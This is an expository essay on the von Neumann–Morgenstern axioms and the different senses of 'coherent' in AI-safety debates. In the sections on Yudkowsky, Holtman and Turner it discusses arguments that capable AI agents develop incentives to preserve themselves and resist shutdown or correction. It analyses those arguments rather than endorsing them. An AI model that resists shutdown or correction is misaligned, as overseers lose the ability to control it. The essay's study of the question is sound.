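# Whether the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms capture rational coherence

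## The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and what they leave open

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices fit together. An agent here is anything that deliberates and acts. The theorem applies to preferences among options whose results depend on chance. If an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, the VNM axioms, then we can assign a number to each possible result so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher average number. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

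People who debate what advanced AI agents will be like often rely on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem when they call an agent "coherent", though many of them mean more by the word than the four axioms contain, such as accurate beliefs or lasting goals. Whether the axioms capture rational coherence therefore depends partly on what they require.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the practice of ranking gambles by an average to Blaise Pascal, who held that a gamble is worth its average payout in money. But most people would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $50 or $150, which has the same average payout, and they do not seem irrational for it. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings, which he took to be the logarithm of total wealth for everyone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead allowed each agent its own scale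 of value, over results of any kind, which an observer can recover from the agent's preferences.

### Outcomes and lotteries

For example, a software agent might buy computing time for a company to run one job. The job can finish tonight (T), finish tomorrow (M) or never finish (N). The company has already paid a flat fee, so only which of these happens matters to the agent. T, M and N are the outcomes that the agent's preferences rank.

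A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. Suppose the agent can try a cheap server that completes the job tonight with probability 0.5. If the server fails, the agent can join a queue, from which the job finishes tomorrow with probability 0.4 and otherwise never. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives a lottery with a 0.5 chance of tonight (T), 0.2 of tomorrow (M) and 0.3 of never (N).

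That multiplication relies on the assumption that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists this as a technical assumption. An agent that disliked sitting through two draws instead of one would not fit the theory, unless the modeller included the unpleasant wait in the outcomes.

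Let A, B and C be any lotteries, where a certain outcome also counts as a lottery. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, so A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not. A ~ B means that the agent is indifferent between A and B, so both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold. The lottery pA + (1−p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

### The four axioms

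- *Completeness*: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1−q)C.
- *Independence*: for all A, B and C, and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

Completeness requires the agent to judge, for every pair of lotteries, that one is better, that the other is better, or that they are exactly equal. It doesn't allow the agent to find two lotteries incomparable, and philosophers dispute whether rationality requires this much. Transitivity requires, for example, that if the purchasing agent likes tonight at least as much as tomorrow, and tomorrow at least as much as never, it likes tonight at least as much as never.

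Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad, or so good, that its probability stops mattering. The agent would violate the axiom if it preferred "tomorrow for certain" to every gamble between tonight and never, however small the risk of never. Some people find continuity unreasonable because they would not risk death for $10, however small the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which also carries a small risk of death.

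Of the four axioms, independence contributes most to the theorem. Suppose the agent prefers M for certain to an even chance of T or N. It then learns that the provider cancels one order in ten, whichever option it chooses, and that a cancelled order leaves it with N. The choice is now 0.9 M and 0.1 N against 0.45 T and 0.55 N. Both options include the same added 0.1 chance of N, so under independence the agent must still prefer the first. People often violate independence in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and many stand by their answers afterwards.

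None of the axioms is beyond challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists four standing problems for expected utility theory: infinite value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Infinite value bears on continuity, incomparable goods on completeness, and risk aversion on independence. Imprecise probabilities are a different sort of problem, because the VNM axioms assume exact probabilities.

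The independence axiom is too weak if it is stated in only one direction, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: if B is at least as good as A, then B mixed with C is at least as good as A mixed with C in the same proportion. A purchasing agent that faces only T and N might care solely about having some chance of finishing tonight. It would be indifferent between a one-in-a-million chance and certainty, and would prefer both to no chance. This agent satisfies the one-way condition and the other three axioms, but its preferences can't be represented by averaging numerical values for T and N, weighted by probability. Its indifference between T for certain and a half chance of T would require T and N to have the same value, yet it prefers T. The two-way version above excludes this agent.

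### The theorem, and how to build u

Let u be a function that assigns a real number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its u. The theorem, for a finite set of outcomes, is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is some u such that, for all A and B,

A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B.

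Results of this form, called representation theorems, show that a numerical function can describe preferences that follow a certain pattern.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If an agent ranks lotteries by expected u, the ranking is complete and transitive because the order of numbers is. Independence holds because mixing A and B with the same C, keeping the same positive probability p on each, multiplies both expected utilities by p and adds the same amount to each, which preserves their order. Continuity holds because the expected utility of a mixture varies continuously between those of its parts as the probabilities change.

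The other half of the theorem derives u from the axioms, and its proof shows how to measure u. We fix the scale by setting u(T) = 1 for the best outcome and u(N) = 0 for the worst. To find u(M), we offer the agent a choice between M for certain and a gamble that gives T with probability p and N with probability 1−p. The agent takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and M when p is close to 0. At some value of p in between, it is indifferent, and that value is u(M). For example, if the agent is indifferent at p = 0.6, then u(M) = 0.6.

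There is exactly one such point. Independence makes the agent prefer gambles with a higher probability of T, so its preference cannot switch back and forth as p rises. Continuity rules out a jump from worse than M to better than M with no indifference in between. If the gamble at the switching point were strictly worse than M, it would still be worse after a small enough increase in p, so that point would not be the switching point. Likewise, if the gamble were strictly better than M, it would still be better after a small enough decrease in p.

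The agent's verdict on the cheap server now follows. Its lottery was 0.5 T, 0.2 M and 0.3 N.

1. The agent is indifferent between M and the gamble 0.6 T, 0.4 N. By independence it is also indifferent if that gamble replaces M inside the larger lottery. The 0.2 chance of M becomes a 0.12 chance of T and a 0.08 chance of N.
2. Adding up, the cheap server ties with a plain gamble of 0.62 T and 0.38 N.
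3. M for certain ties with 0.60 T and 0.40 N.
4. These two plain gambles share a 0.60 chance of T and a 0.38 chance of N. They differ only in the remaining 0.02, which is T in one and N in the other. The agent prefers T to N, so by independence it prefers the first gamble, and by transitivity it prefers the cheap server to M.

The expected utility formula gives the same result: 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.62, compared with 0.6 for M. The formula is shorthand for the substitution in steps 1 and 2, which reduces any lottery over the three outcomes to some chance of T and otherwise N. The lottery's expected utility is that chance of T.

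If the agent takes M anyway, something in the chain has failed, but the choice alone does not show what. The agent may violate independence, or the measurement of 0.6 may have been inaccurate. M beats the cheap server for any agent whose u(M) is above 0.625, so an error of 0.03 in locating the point of indifference can make a consistent agent look inconsistent. Concluding from such a choice that an agent violates the axioms therefore requires precise measurements of its points of indifference.

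Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, broke the whole proof into small lemmas like those above and wrote them in Lean 4, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the assumptions. Lean does not check the assumptions themselves. Li's continuity axiom also covers cases where B ties with A, and in those cases it requires some mixture of A with the worse lottery C to be strictly better than B. Independence rules that out. Every lottery ties with itself, so an agent could satisfy Li's axioms as printed only by being indifferent among all lotteries. Requiring A ≻ B ≻ C, as above, fixes the problem.

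The function u is not unique, because multiplying it by a positive number and adding any constant leaves the ranking of every lottery unchanged. With T at 120, M at 80 and N at 20, for instance, the cheap server scores 82 and still beats M. Any other change would misrank some lotteries. Squaring the original numbers, for example, keeps T above M above N but lowers M to 0.36. An even chance of T or N, which scores 0.5, would then beat M, although the agent prefers M.

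The preferences therefore fix only the relative distances between outcomes. For this agent, tomorrow lies six tenths of the way from never to tonight. Because the preferences fix no zero and no unit, u doesn't measure how much the agent cares in any absolute sense, and it gives no way to compare the strength of the agent's preferences with another agent's. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, two people may rank three holidays and every lottery over them identically, even though one is thrilled by the top choice and the other finds it merely the least bad.

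### What kind of thing u is

The theorem doesn't require the agent to contain u, compute with it, or have any notion of utility. The purchasing agent might multiply probabilities by stored values, consult a huge table of ranked lotteries that an engineer typed in, or run a neural network in which nobody can find a number for M. If the preferences are the same, the theorem applies to all three and yields the same u. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* makes a similar point about expected utility in general, describing it as a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures, which agents can meet just by acting as if they were maximizing.

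Philosophers disagree about whether utility is anything more than a representation of preferences. Buchak distinguishes formalists from psychological realists. For formalists, utility is a convenient way to write down preferences and refers to nothing real. Psychological realists think it corresponds to something in the agent, such as strength of desire, though they can still hold that preferences partly constitute utilities. The theorem is compatible with both positions, so it is not evidence that an agent who satisfies the axioms has an internally represented goal.

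Buchak also distinguishes two meanings of "maximize expected utility", and the difference matters when judging an artificial agent. The phrase can mean "given your utility function, maximize its expectation", or it can mean "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximize". Only the second is equivalent to satisfying the axioms. Suppose the company's engineers gave the purchasing agent a target score of 1 for tonight, 0.9 for tomorrow and 0 for never, but its choices all fit utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. The agent satisfies every axiom even though it fails to maximize the expected score its engineers wrote.

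The axioms also do not test whether preferences are sensible. An agent that would rather a job never finish than finish tomorrow, and rather it finish tomorrow than tonight, could satisfy them as easily as an agent with the reverse ranking. If the agent steadily worked to keep jobs from finishing, the company using it would have a serious problem, but that behavior would not violate the axioms. Buchak compares the axioms to logic, which can show that a set of beliefs is consistent without showing that any of them fits the evidence.

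### What von Neumann and Morgenstern took as given

The theorem takes as given a set of outcomes, a probability for each outcome in each lottery, a single moment of choice, and a way of matching the agent's acts to lotteries. A fuller notion of coherence may add requirements on any of these.

The modeller chooses the outcomes. T, M and N were enough for the purchasing agent because the fee was flat. If prices varied and the agent cared about them, the outcomes would have to include the price, as in "tonight, for $40". An outcome can also be a whole history, meaning the full sequence of states and actions. This matters if the agent cares whether it bumped another team's job off a server to get its own done. If outcomes are only final states, two purchases that both end in T are the same outcome, and an agent that prefers one of them appears to contradict itself. The contradiction disappears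 if outcomes are histories, because the two purchases are then different outcomes. The axioms do not specify which description to use, and a modeller who may redraw the outcomes after seeing the choices can make almost any agent's choices fit the axioms.

The theorem also requires preferences over *all* lotteries on the chosen outcomes, including the many that no provider will ever sell. If an observer has only seen the agent choose tonight over tomorrow and tomorrow over never, any three descending numbers will fit those choices. The choices give no evidence about whether the agent satisfies independence.

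Von Neumann and Morgenstern treat probabilities as objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*. The agent is supposed to know that the cheap server fails half the time. Real buyers seldom have such figures and rely instead on a provider's advertised failure rate, some logs and a guess about whether tonight is typical. If the purchasing agent convinces itself, against its own logs, that the server never fails, its preferences among lotteries with stated odds can still satisfy all four axioms while it repeatedly makes bad purchases. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences, but these probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, which may also be wrong.

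The axioms also leave open how an agent's preferences at different times should relate, because they constrain only how it ranks lotteries at one moment. The cheap server option was a two-stage plan to try the server and join the queue if it failed. A rule like this, which fixes the agent's action in every situation it could meet, is a policy. Choosing a policy can be treated as choosing a single lottery, which is how the figures 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 arose. Suppose the server fails at nine in the evening. The agent then has a 0.4 chance of M and a 0.6 chance of N if it joins the queue, worth 0.24 by its afternoon utilities, against 0 for giving up. If by nine it has come to prefer N (never) to M (tomorrow), it will abandon the job. Its afternoon and evening preferences each satisfy the axioms, so any demand that it carry out the plan, or keep the goal it started with, has to come from outside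 them.

Finally, the axioms do not settle which lottery each act amounts to. That depends on the probability of each outcome supposing the agent performs the act, which decision theorists interpret either as how likely the outcome is given the news that the agent has performed the act, or as how likely the act is to cause the outcome. The two interpretations agree for most purchases. Buchak describes the standard case where they differ, Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if a predictor with a perfect record predicted that the agent would take only the closed box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. On the first interpretation, taking only the closed box is close to a sure $1 million and taking both is close to a sure $1,000. On the causal interpretation, the contents are already in place, so taking both adds $1,000 whatever they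 are. Two agents can therefore have the same utility function for money and satisfy all four axioms, yet one takes only the closed box and the other takes both.

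## Identifying what someone means by "coherent"

Since 2019 the researcher Koen Holtman had been working on designs for AI systems that people could reliably shut down. In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks it will be extremely hard to make advanced AI do what people want, asked him which "coherence constraint" such a system would violate and how the violation would help. Yudkowsky doubted that any useful violation would last. He suspected that if people trained a simple AI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 and then made it far more intelligent, it would begin to act as if 2 + 2 = 4.

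Holtman answered that his agent's model of its own hardware and software would be inaccurate because it left out the shutdown mechanism. The four VNM axioms allow this, just as they allowed the purchasing agent's false belief that the cheap server never fails. They constrain preferences, and Holtman had named a constraint on beliefs.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, proposed a definition that did use the axioms. *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, which he posted as TurnTrout, shows that in one small model an agent that lets people correct it would be "VNM-incoherent", except in trivial cases. Holtman welcomed the precision but doubted that the definition matched Yudkowsky's. He commented under the post that the four axioms do very little to define or narrow down rational behavior. He thought Yudkowsky meant something much stronger, which implies that a coherent agent will always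 or almost always develop an incentive to preserve itself. He later suggested that Yudkowsky might instead have meant immunity to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose money whatever happens.

Within a single discussion, "coherent" could mean having an accurate model of oneself, satisfying the VNM axioms, being immune to certain losing bets, or having a reason to stay in operation. An agent can have some of these properties without the others, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the rest.

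### Not working against oneself

Yudkowsky had explained the word two months earlier, in conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. When they discussed how agents become good at difficult tasks, Yudkowsky said that the parts of an agent's thinking have to work well together. Ngo asked whether he meant something like self-control, or the ability to think about one's own thinking. Yudkowsky replied that he meant avoiding a series of trades like giving five apples for something on Monday, trading it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trading the oranges for four apples.

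An agent that does this ends up one apple short. Its strategy is dominated, meaning that some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own preferences. Here, that alternative was keeping the five apples. If the agent holds all the preferences behind these trades at once, transitivity requires it to like four apples at least as much as five, so an agent that prefers five violates the axiom. But the trades happen on different days, and an agent whose tastes changed between them could make every trade while satisfying all four axioms at each moment. Coherence in Yudkowsky's example therefore requires some stability over time, which the axioms do not require.

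Yudkowsky also applied the word well beyond trading, saying he could see coherence in a cat that crosses a room without tripping over itself, and in a long chain of arithmetic that ends in a statement that is still true and still about numbers. He argued that nothing inside the cat or the mathematician has to enforce this at every point, because small steps that each fit their neighbors can add up to a whole that works, like the photons in a laser beam. Nate Soares, who moderated the dialogue, extended the comparison to plans, saying that a plan that can steer events to a distant target cannot have parts that keep undoing one another's work. He added that the theorems don't determine which target the plan aims at.

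The theorems support the apples-and-oranges example far better than they support the cat example. A cat can walk gracefully and still prefer tuna to chicken, chicken to beef and beef to tuna. Yudkowsky thinks utility is the single structure that all these cases imperfectly reflect, but he also said he had not worked out the exercises that would lead other people to see it, so anyone he hasn't already convinced has only an analogy to go on.

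Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether the predictive successes of economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo space program was much deeper evidence. Apollo showed that people can direct a vast number of actions toward one goal. But NASA could reach the Moon whether or not its engineers satisfied the independence axiom, so the landing is little evidence about that axiom.

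Holtman raised a practical difficulty with testing for this kind of coherence. Suppose a developer trains a very capable AI to lose at poker. Its opponents will easily take its money, and a tester who counts the money will conclude that the AI is exploitable. But the AI is doing extremely well by its own preferences. Losses count as incoherence only if the agent would rather have avoided them, so the tester has to know what the agent prefers before the test begins.

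### Having probabilities as well as utilities

John Wentworth, who defends coherence arguments, denies that the VNM theorem is the main coherence theorem, partly because it takes the odds as given. He thinks it's debatable whether the theorem is one at all. He points instead to results such as Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities from preferences, and the complete class theorem in statistics, which connects decision rules that no alternative dominates with rules that maximize expected utility under some set of probabilities. Roughly, Wentworth says, these theorems show that a system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or throws away resources it could have kept without giving up anything else it wanted. Other writers dispute whether any theorem shows this.

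Yudkowsky's replies to Ngo fit Wentworth's reading. Yudkowsky said that probability obeys "its own, simpler coherence constraints", though he also described utility as the origin of probability within minds. An agent has to decide how much to spend on preparing for each possible future, and he argued that someone can pump money out of it unless it gives those futures numerical weights. In this sense, a coherent agent needs consistent degrees of belief of its own, as well as the ability to rank lotteries correctly when somebody else has supplied the odds.

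Wentworth also answers the complaint that all behavior maximizes something. Any behavior does maximize some utility function, since we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent in fact brought about and 0 to everything else. Wentworth instead infers the agent's preferences from the resources it spends. If it spends money or fuel to get from Y to X, it prefers X to Y. If it could have reached X by spending less, however the world turned out to be, it wasted resources and does not count as a maximizer.

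This restriction gives the claim some content, but only by adding an assumption about what counts as a resource and whether the agent wants to save it. A hiker who takes the long way home has wasted energy only if the walk itself was worth nothing to her. Wentworth accepts that the theorems don't supply this assumption and that it needs its own argument.

He also notes that an idealized financial market wastes nothing in the relevant sense but does not, in general, behave like a single expected utility maximizer. So even on his account, avoiding waste is different from having one utility function. He thinks no one has yet discovered the theorem that would properly describe coherence, and he bases his case on the number of different results that seem to support the same conclusion.

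### Staying on a task

In the same dialogue, Ngo used the word differently. He imagined an AI trained to carry out scientific experiments over a few hours or days. It is very good at understanding the data, but if it runs for a week or a month it "loses coherence" and forgets what it is doing, as he said the language model GPT-3 did. His explanation was that long-term memory is a specific skill, and an agent may never acquire it if its training doesn't reward it.

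Yudkowsky replied that limiting how far back an AI can attend was one of the obvious precautions, though he did not think such precautions would be enough to make a powerful system safe. He recalled that TransformerXL, an earlier language model, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (the fragments of text that such models process) and could then handle about 4,000. An AI might therefore keep working for longer than its training seemed to prepare it for.

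If someone reports that AI systems are becoming more coherent because they can work alone for longer, the report may be accurate and important, but it concerns memory and persistence, which the VNM axioms don't address. An agent that woke each morning with no memory of the day before could still satisfy the axioms within each day. A mathematician could spend ten years on one proof and still violate independence in Allais's pair of choices.

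### Having a reason to stay switched on

Holtman took Yudkowsky's "coherent" to mean self-preserving. Yudkowsky did not define it that way, but some of his remarks invite the reading. Soares had compared shutting down an AI to scattering a laser beam. If a plan is good at correcting for whatever pushes it off target, people who want to be able to stop it need it to leave one particular kind of interference uncorrected. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy and wrote that it conveyed why corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, is "anticoherent". In his view, corrigibility conflicts with whatever makes a system good at generating powerful plans.

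But Yudkowsky offered this as a claim about what happens by default, in the systems people are likely to build first. When Ngo summarized him as holding that an AI capable of very difficult tasks will need a certain kind of search, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary in every possible design.

The difference affects what would count as a refutation. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every agent satisfying the VNM axioms has an incentive to preserve itself. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to shutting down when asked and 0 to everything else, and ranks lotteries by expected utility, satisfies all four axioms and has no reason to prevent its own shutdown. This example doesn't refute Yudkowsky's forecast, which depends on what training tends to produce.

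Yudkowsky also asked readers not to describe any point in the dialogue as his main idea, and to report his statements as replies. He said he spends time on whichever point the other person finds hard to accept. That is a good reason to be careful with a single quotation about coherence from anyone, since a speaker may stress one sense of the word only because somebody has just questioned it.

### Defining coherence without presupposing rationality

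In *Coherence*, the philosopher Ram Neta argues that philosophers have no neutral definition with which to settle such disputes, and that nobody can say what kind of coherence rationality requires without already using the idea of rationality. One of his examples is Vacillating Vanya, who prefers chocolate to vanilla until he orders chocolate, and then prefers vanilla. If he then orders vanilla, his preference flips back. Neta presents this as extreme incoherence, yet Vanya's preferences can satisfy the VNM axioms at every moment.

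Neta wants an account of coherence that covers beliefs, plans, preferences and even stories, at a moment or over time. Formal measures of coherence usually apply only to sets of propositions, and they can give different scores to the same information. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the propositions are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Five independent claims, each with a probability of 1/2, score 1 when listed separately. If we join all five into one claim and list one of them again beside it, the pair scores 2, although we have added no information.

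Neta says that the pair will score higher than the list of five, which isn't always true. Five claims that are all true or all false together, again with a probability of 1/2, score 16 as a list and only 2 as a pair. But his objection still holds, because in both cases the score depends on how we divide up the information.

Neta identifies coherence with the "most inclusive non-derivatively wide-scope constraint" of rationality, meaning the one that contains all the others of that kind. A narrow-scope constraint forbids a single attitude, such as believing a contradiction. A wide-scope constraint forbids a combination, such as believing a claim while also believing its negation. The word "non-derivatively" excludes constraints that forbid a combination only because part of it is already forbidden. For example, if you ought not to believe a contradiction, it follows that you ought not to believe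 one while also believing that tomorrow is Tuesday, but the belief about Tuesday is irrelevant. Neta accepts some narrow-scope constraints of rationality, but he reports that John Broome denies there are any.

Neta identifies the constraints by asking which ones we could violate without ruin only if we were lucky. He treats this as a necessary condition for a requirement of rationality, so a constraint could pass the test without being a requirement. His list includes consistent beliefs, probabilities that follow the usual rules, proper updating on evidence, and not desiring something while disbelieving that it would be good. The VNM axioms cover none of these, though they do cover transitive preferences, which he also mentions.

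If Neta is right, we have to ask of each axiom whether rationality requires it, because we can't assess the axioms against an independent definition of coherence. Different axioms may also need different defenses. Neta says that a set of attitudes is incoherent when a reason to accept one part gives a reason to reject another. Intransitive preferences fit that description, but incomplete ones don't obviously fit it. Someone who neither prefers one of two careers nor is indifferent between them violates completeness, but none of the preferences she does have conflict. To show that rationality requires completeness, its defenders probably have to show that there is something wrong with incomplete preferences other than conflict.

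### Arguments that change the meaning halfway

Suppose someone argues that agents who make self-defeating trades lose resources, so developers will train them not to, and advanced agents will therefore be coherent. They then argue that coherent agents protect their goals and resist being switched off, so advanced agents will too. In the first step, "coherent" means avoiding dominated strategies. That doesn't establish what the agent wants, but the second step requires an agent with a stake in its own future.

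Adding three premises can repair the argument: the agent wants something that it can get only by continuing to run, it understands that a shutdown would prevent this, and it doesn't care more about complying with requests to stop than about getting what it wants. All three may be true of a particular AI, and researchers can investigate them, but showing that the AI makes no self-defeating trades doesn't establish any of them.

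Skeptics also make this mistake. A critic may notice that a chatbot loses track of its instructions in a long session and conclude that it has no consistent preferences for a utility function to describe. But forgetting its instructions is evidence that the chatbot can't stay on a task. To find out whether it satisfies the VNM axioms, the critic would have to offer it a series of choices between lotteries, quickly enough that its preferences have no time to change.

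When someone calls an agent coherent, it helps to ask what the agent could do that they would count as incoherent. Yudkowsky's example was a losing series of trades, and Ngo's was an agent that forgets its experiment. The table lists the main answers.

| Sense of "coherent" | What it demands | Do the VNM axioms entail it? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the VNM axioms | A complete, transitive, continuous and independent ranking of lotteries at one moment | Yes, by definition | Many choices between lotteries with stated odds, close together in time |
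| Avoids dominated strategies | Never doing worse, by its own preferences, than an available alternative guarantees | For a single choice with known odds, yes. Over a series, the agent must also keep its preferences fixed and plan ahead | Series of trades, scored by the agent's own preferences |
| Has probabilities as well as utilities | Degrees of belief that fit together and guide its choices | No, because the theorem takes the odds as given | Bets on events for which nobody has stated the odds |
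| Has an accurate model of the world and itself | Beliefs that match the facts | No | Comparing its predictions with what happens |
| Stays on a task | Remembering and pursuing the same job for weeks | No | Long jobs with interruptions |
| Has an incentive to preserve itself | A reason to prevent its own shutdown | No | Whether it gives up something it values to avoid shutdown |
| Meets every rational constraint on combinations of attitudes | Beliefs, plans and preferences that fit together, now and over time | No, because the axioms cover only preferences at one moment | A separate test for each constraint |

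## Deciding what the preferences are about: states, histories or actions

An agent can seem to contradict itself under one description of its outcomes and not under another, so we have to fix the outcomes before we can test the VNM axioms. Suppose a traveler pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are cities, she has spent $150 to end up where she started, but if they are whole trips, she has bought a round trip, which can be a sensible purchase. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, takes this example from Yudkowsky, who had presented it as a case of incoherence, though it is one only if the outcomes are cities.

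### Any behavior maximizes something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that if preferences can be about histories, all behavior maximizes some utility function. One of his examples was a robot that only twitches. Wentworth tries to answer this complaint by looking at resources.

Suppose the robot has one arm, which is either up or down and starts down. At each of three steps the robot can twitch, which moves the arm to the other position, or rest, which leaves it where it is. Two options at each of three steps make eight possible histories. This robot twitches every time, so the arm goes up, down and up again. If we assign a utility of 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven, the robot has maximized its utility. If it had rested three times, we could have assigned the 1 to that history instead, and we could do the same for any of the others.

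Adding chance doesn't show the robot to be incoherent. With these utilities, the expected utility of a lottery over the eight histories is the probability of three twitches, so a robot that ranked lotteries by that probability would satisfy all four axioms.

If the robot somehow rests at the first step, however, it can no longer produce its favored history, so everything it might do next scores 0 and the function ranks all its options equally. Shah's own version avoids this problem by awarding 1 at every step where the robot does what its policy prescribes, given what has happened so far. Three twitches now score 3, and a robot that rested at the first step can still score 2 by twitching at the others. The highest-scoring action is now exactly what the robot would do in every situation, including those it never meets. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced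 AI?* likewise accepts that coherence is consistent with any history of behavior we might observe.

Shah's robot twitches but does not want to twitch. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might protect its power supply, and Shah agreed that a very capable one would be dangerous. He was attacking the inference from "a superintelligent agent will maximize expected utility" to "it will pursue a goal, whatever gets in the way". If every possible behavior maximizes some utility function, the first statement does not support the second.

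### What each description rules out

We can describe the robot's outcomes in at least four ways.

If outcomes are final states, only the arm's final position matters. Four of the eight histories end with the arm up and four with it down, and the robot has to treat the histories within each group as equally good.

If outcomes are histories of states, the robot can also care about the route. Many human goals depend on history in this way. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment is not enough to determine whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the case of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had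 played the rest.

Histories can also include actions, which matters when two actions have the same effect. If someone clamps the robot's arm, twitching and resting both leave it where it is, so the robot can care whether it tried to move only if histories include its actions. People who follow moral rules often care about actions in this way. For example, someone who objects to lying may object to telling a lie that nobody hears.

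Finally, an outcome can be a whole policy, which includes what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. A judge might want to be someone who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers her one.

The difference between histories and policies matters when an agent prefers to randomize. Suppose at the last step the robot strictly prefers twitching with probability one half to both twitching for certain and resting for certain. If outcomes are histories, this preference violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two options can't be better than both. But if outcomes are policies, "twitch with probability one half" is itself an outcome, and the robot can rank it anywhere.

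| Outcomes | What the agent may care about | What would violate the axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Final states | Where things end up | Choosing up over down in one situation and down over up in another, without being indifferent |
| Histories of states | The route as well | Strictly preferring one of two actions that lead to the same route |
| Histories with actions | The route and what the agent did along it | Strictly preferring a random mix of two histories to both of them |
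| Whole policies | All of the above, and what the agent would have done in other situations | Inconsistent rankings of lotteries over policies, which its behavior never reveals |

Defining outcomes narrowly gives the axioms more content, because the same outcome then turns up in more choices and the agent has more chances to contradict itself. But narrow outcomes also exclude reasonable goals. A tester who looks only at final states will judge the author, the musician and the honest person to be either incoherent or indifferent to what they care about most.

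### Why states don't settle the matter

Ngo argues that accepting this drawback and always using states also fails, because nobody returns to quite the same state. The traveler who gets back to San Francisco is slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip. If her memories and sunburn are part of the state, she has not gone in a circle, and no series of choices can show that her preferences among states are inconsistent.

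If we left memories out of the state, we would misjudge anyone who explores. Someone who walks into an unpromising side street, looks around and walks back may have learned something valuable, but if the state omitted her memories, she would seem to have wasted her effort by returning to where she started.

In everyday life we ignore most such details. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would take that as evidence of incoherent preferences, even though you now remember refusing the first offer. No theorem rules out caring enormously about that memory, or about the exact timing of rustling leaves, so the tester has to decide without help from the axioms that these things don't matter.

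Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and instead talk about "goal-directedness", Shah's term, which more openly depends on judgment. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherent behavior, one based on states and the other on histories, though he still stood by the general argument. The argument is strong against using a theorem to predict what all advanced agents will be like. It matters less when we are judging one particular agent and have a good reason to pick certain outcomes. If a factory buys the robot to leave a gate open at the end of a shift, and its arm holds the gate open only when raised, the manager can ask whether the robot reliably ends with its arm up and ignore rustling leaves.

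### What the agent would have done

Wentworth objected that Shah's construction works less well when we specify what a system would do in every situation, which he thinks we can do quite well in practice. For example, we can run a program many times from different starting points. Shah agreed that when we have this information, the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility is not empty.

The twitching robot illustrates Wentworth's point. Its arm finished in the up position, as we would expect if the robot wanted it there. Suppose we run it again with the arm already up before the last step. The robot twitches, and the arm finishes down. Both positions were available at the last step of each run, and the robot chose a different one each time. If it cares only about final positions, it must be indifferent between up and down.

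But the agent's whole policy, including what it would have done elsewhere, can count against a utility function only if different situations can lead to the same outcome. If outcomes are histories that include actions, Shah's step-by-step function fits both runs perfectly, because no complete history appears in both. Shah therefore seems to have conceded slightly too much.

Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a theorem that meets this condition. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, assume a world with these features:

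- At each time the world is in some state, and the agent chooses an action on the basis of that state and the time.
- The state and the action together fully determine the next state, so nothing happens by chance.
- Only the state at a fixed final time has value. Nothing that happens earlier adds or subtracts any.

According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value. These are exactly the policies whose choices are inconsistent in a way that links all the final states together.

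The proof works backward from the end. Let V(S, t) be the value of the best final state an agent can reach from state S at time t.

1. V(S, t) equals the highest V(S′, t+1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach in one step. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest such value.
2. Suppose there are two states from which the agent could move to either A or B at the same time step. From one of them the policy moves to A, and from the other it moves to B. If the policy is optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, so they are worth the same.
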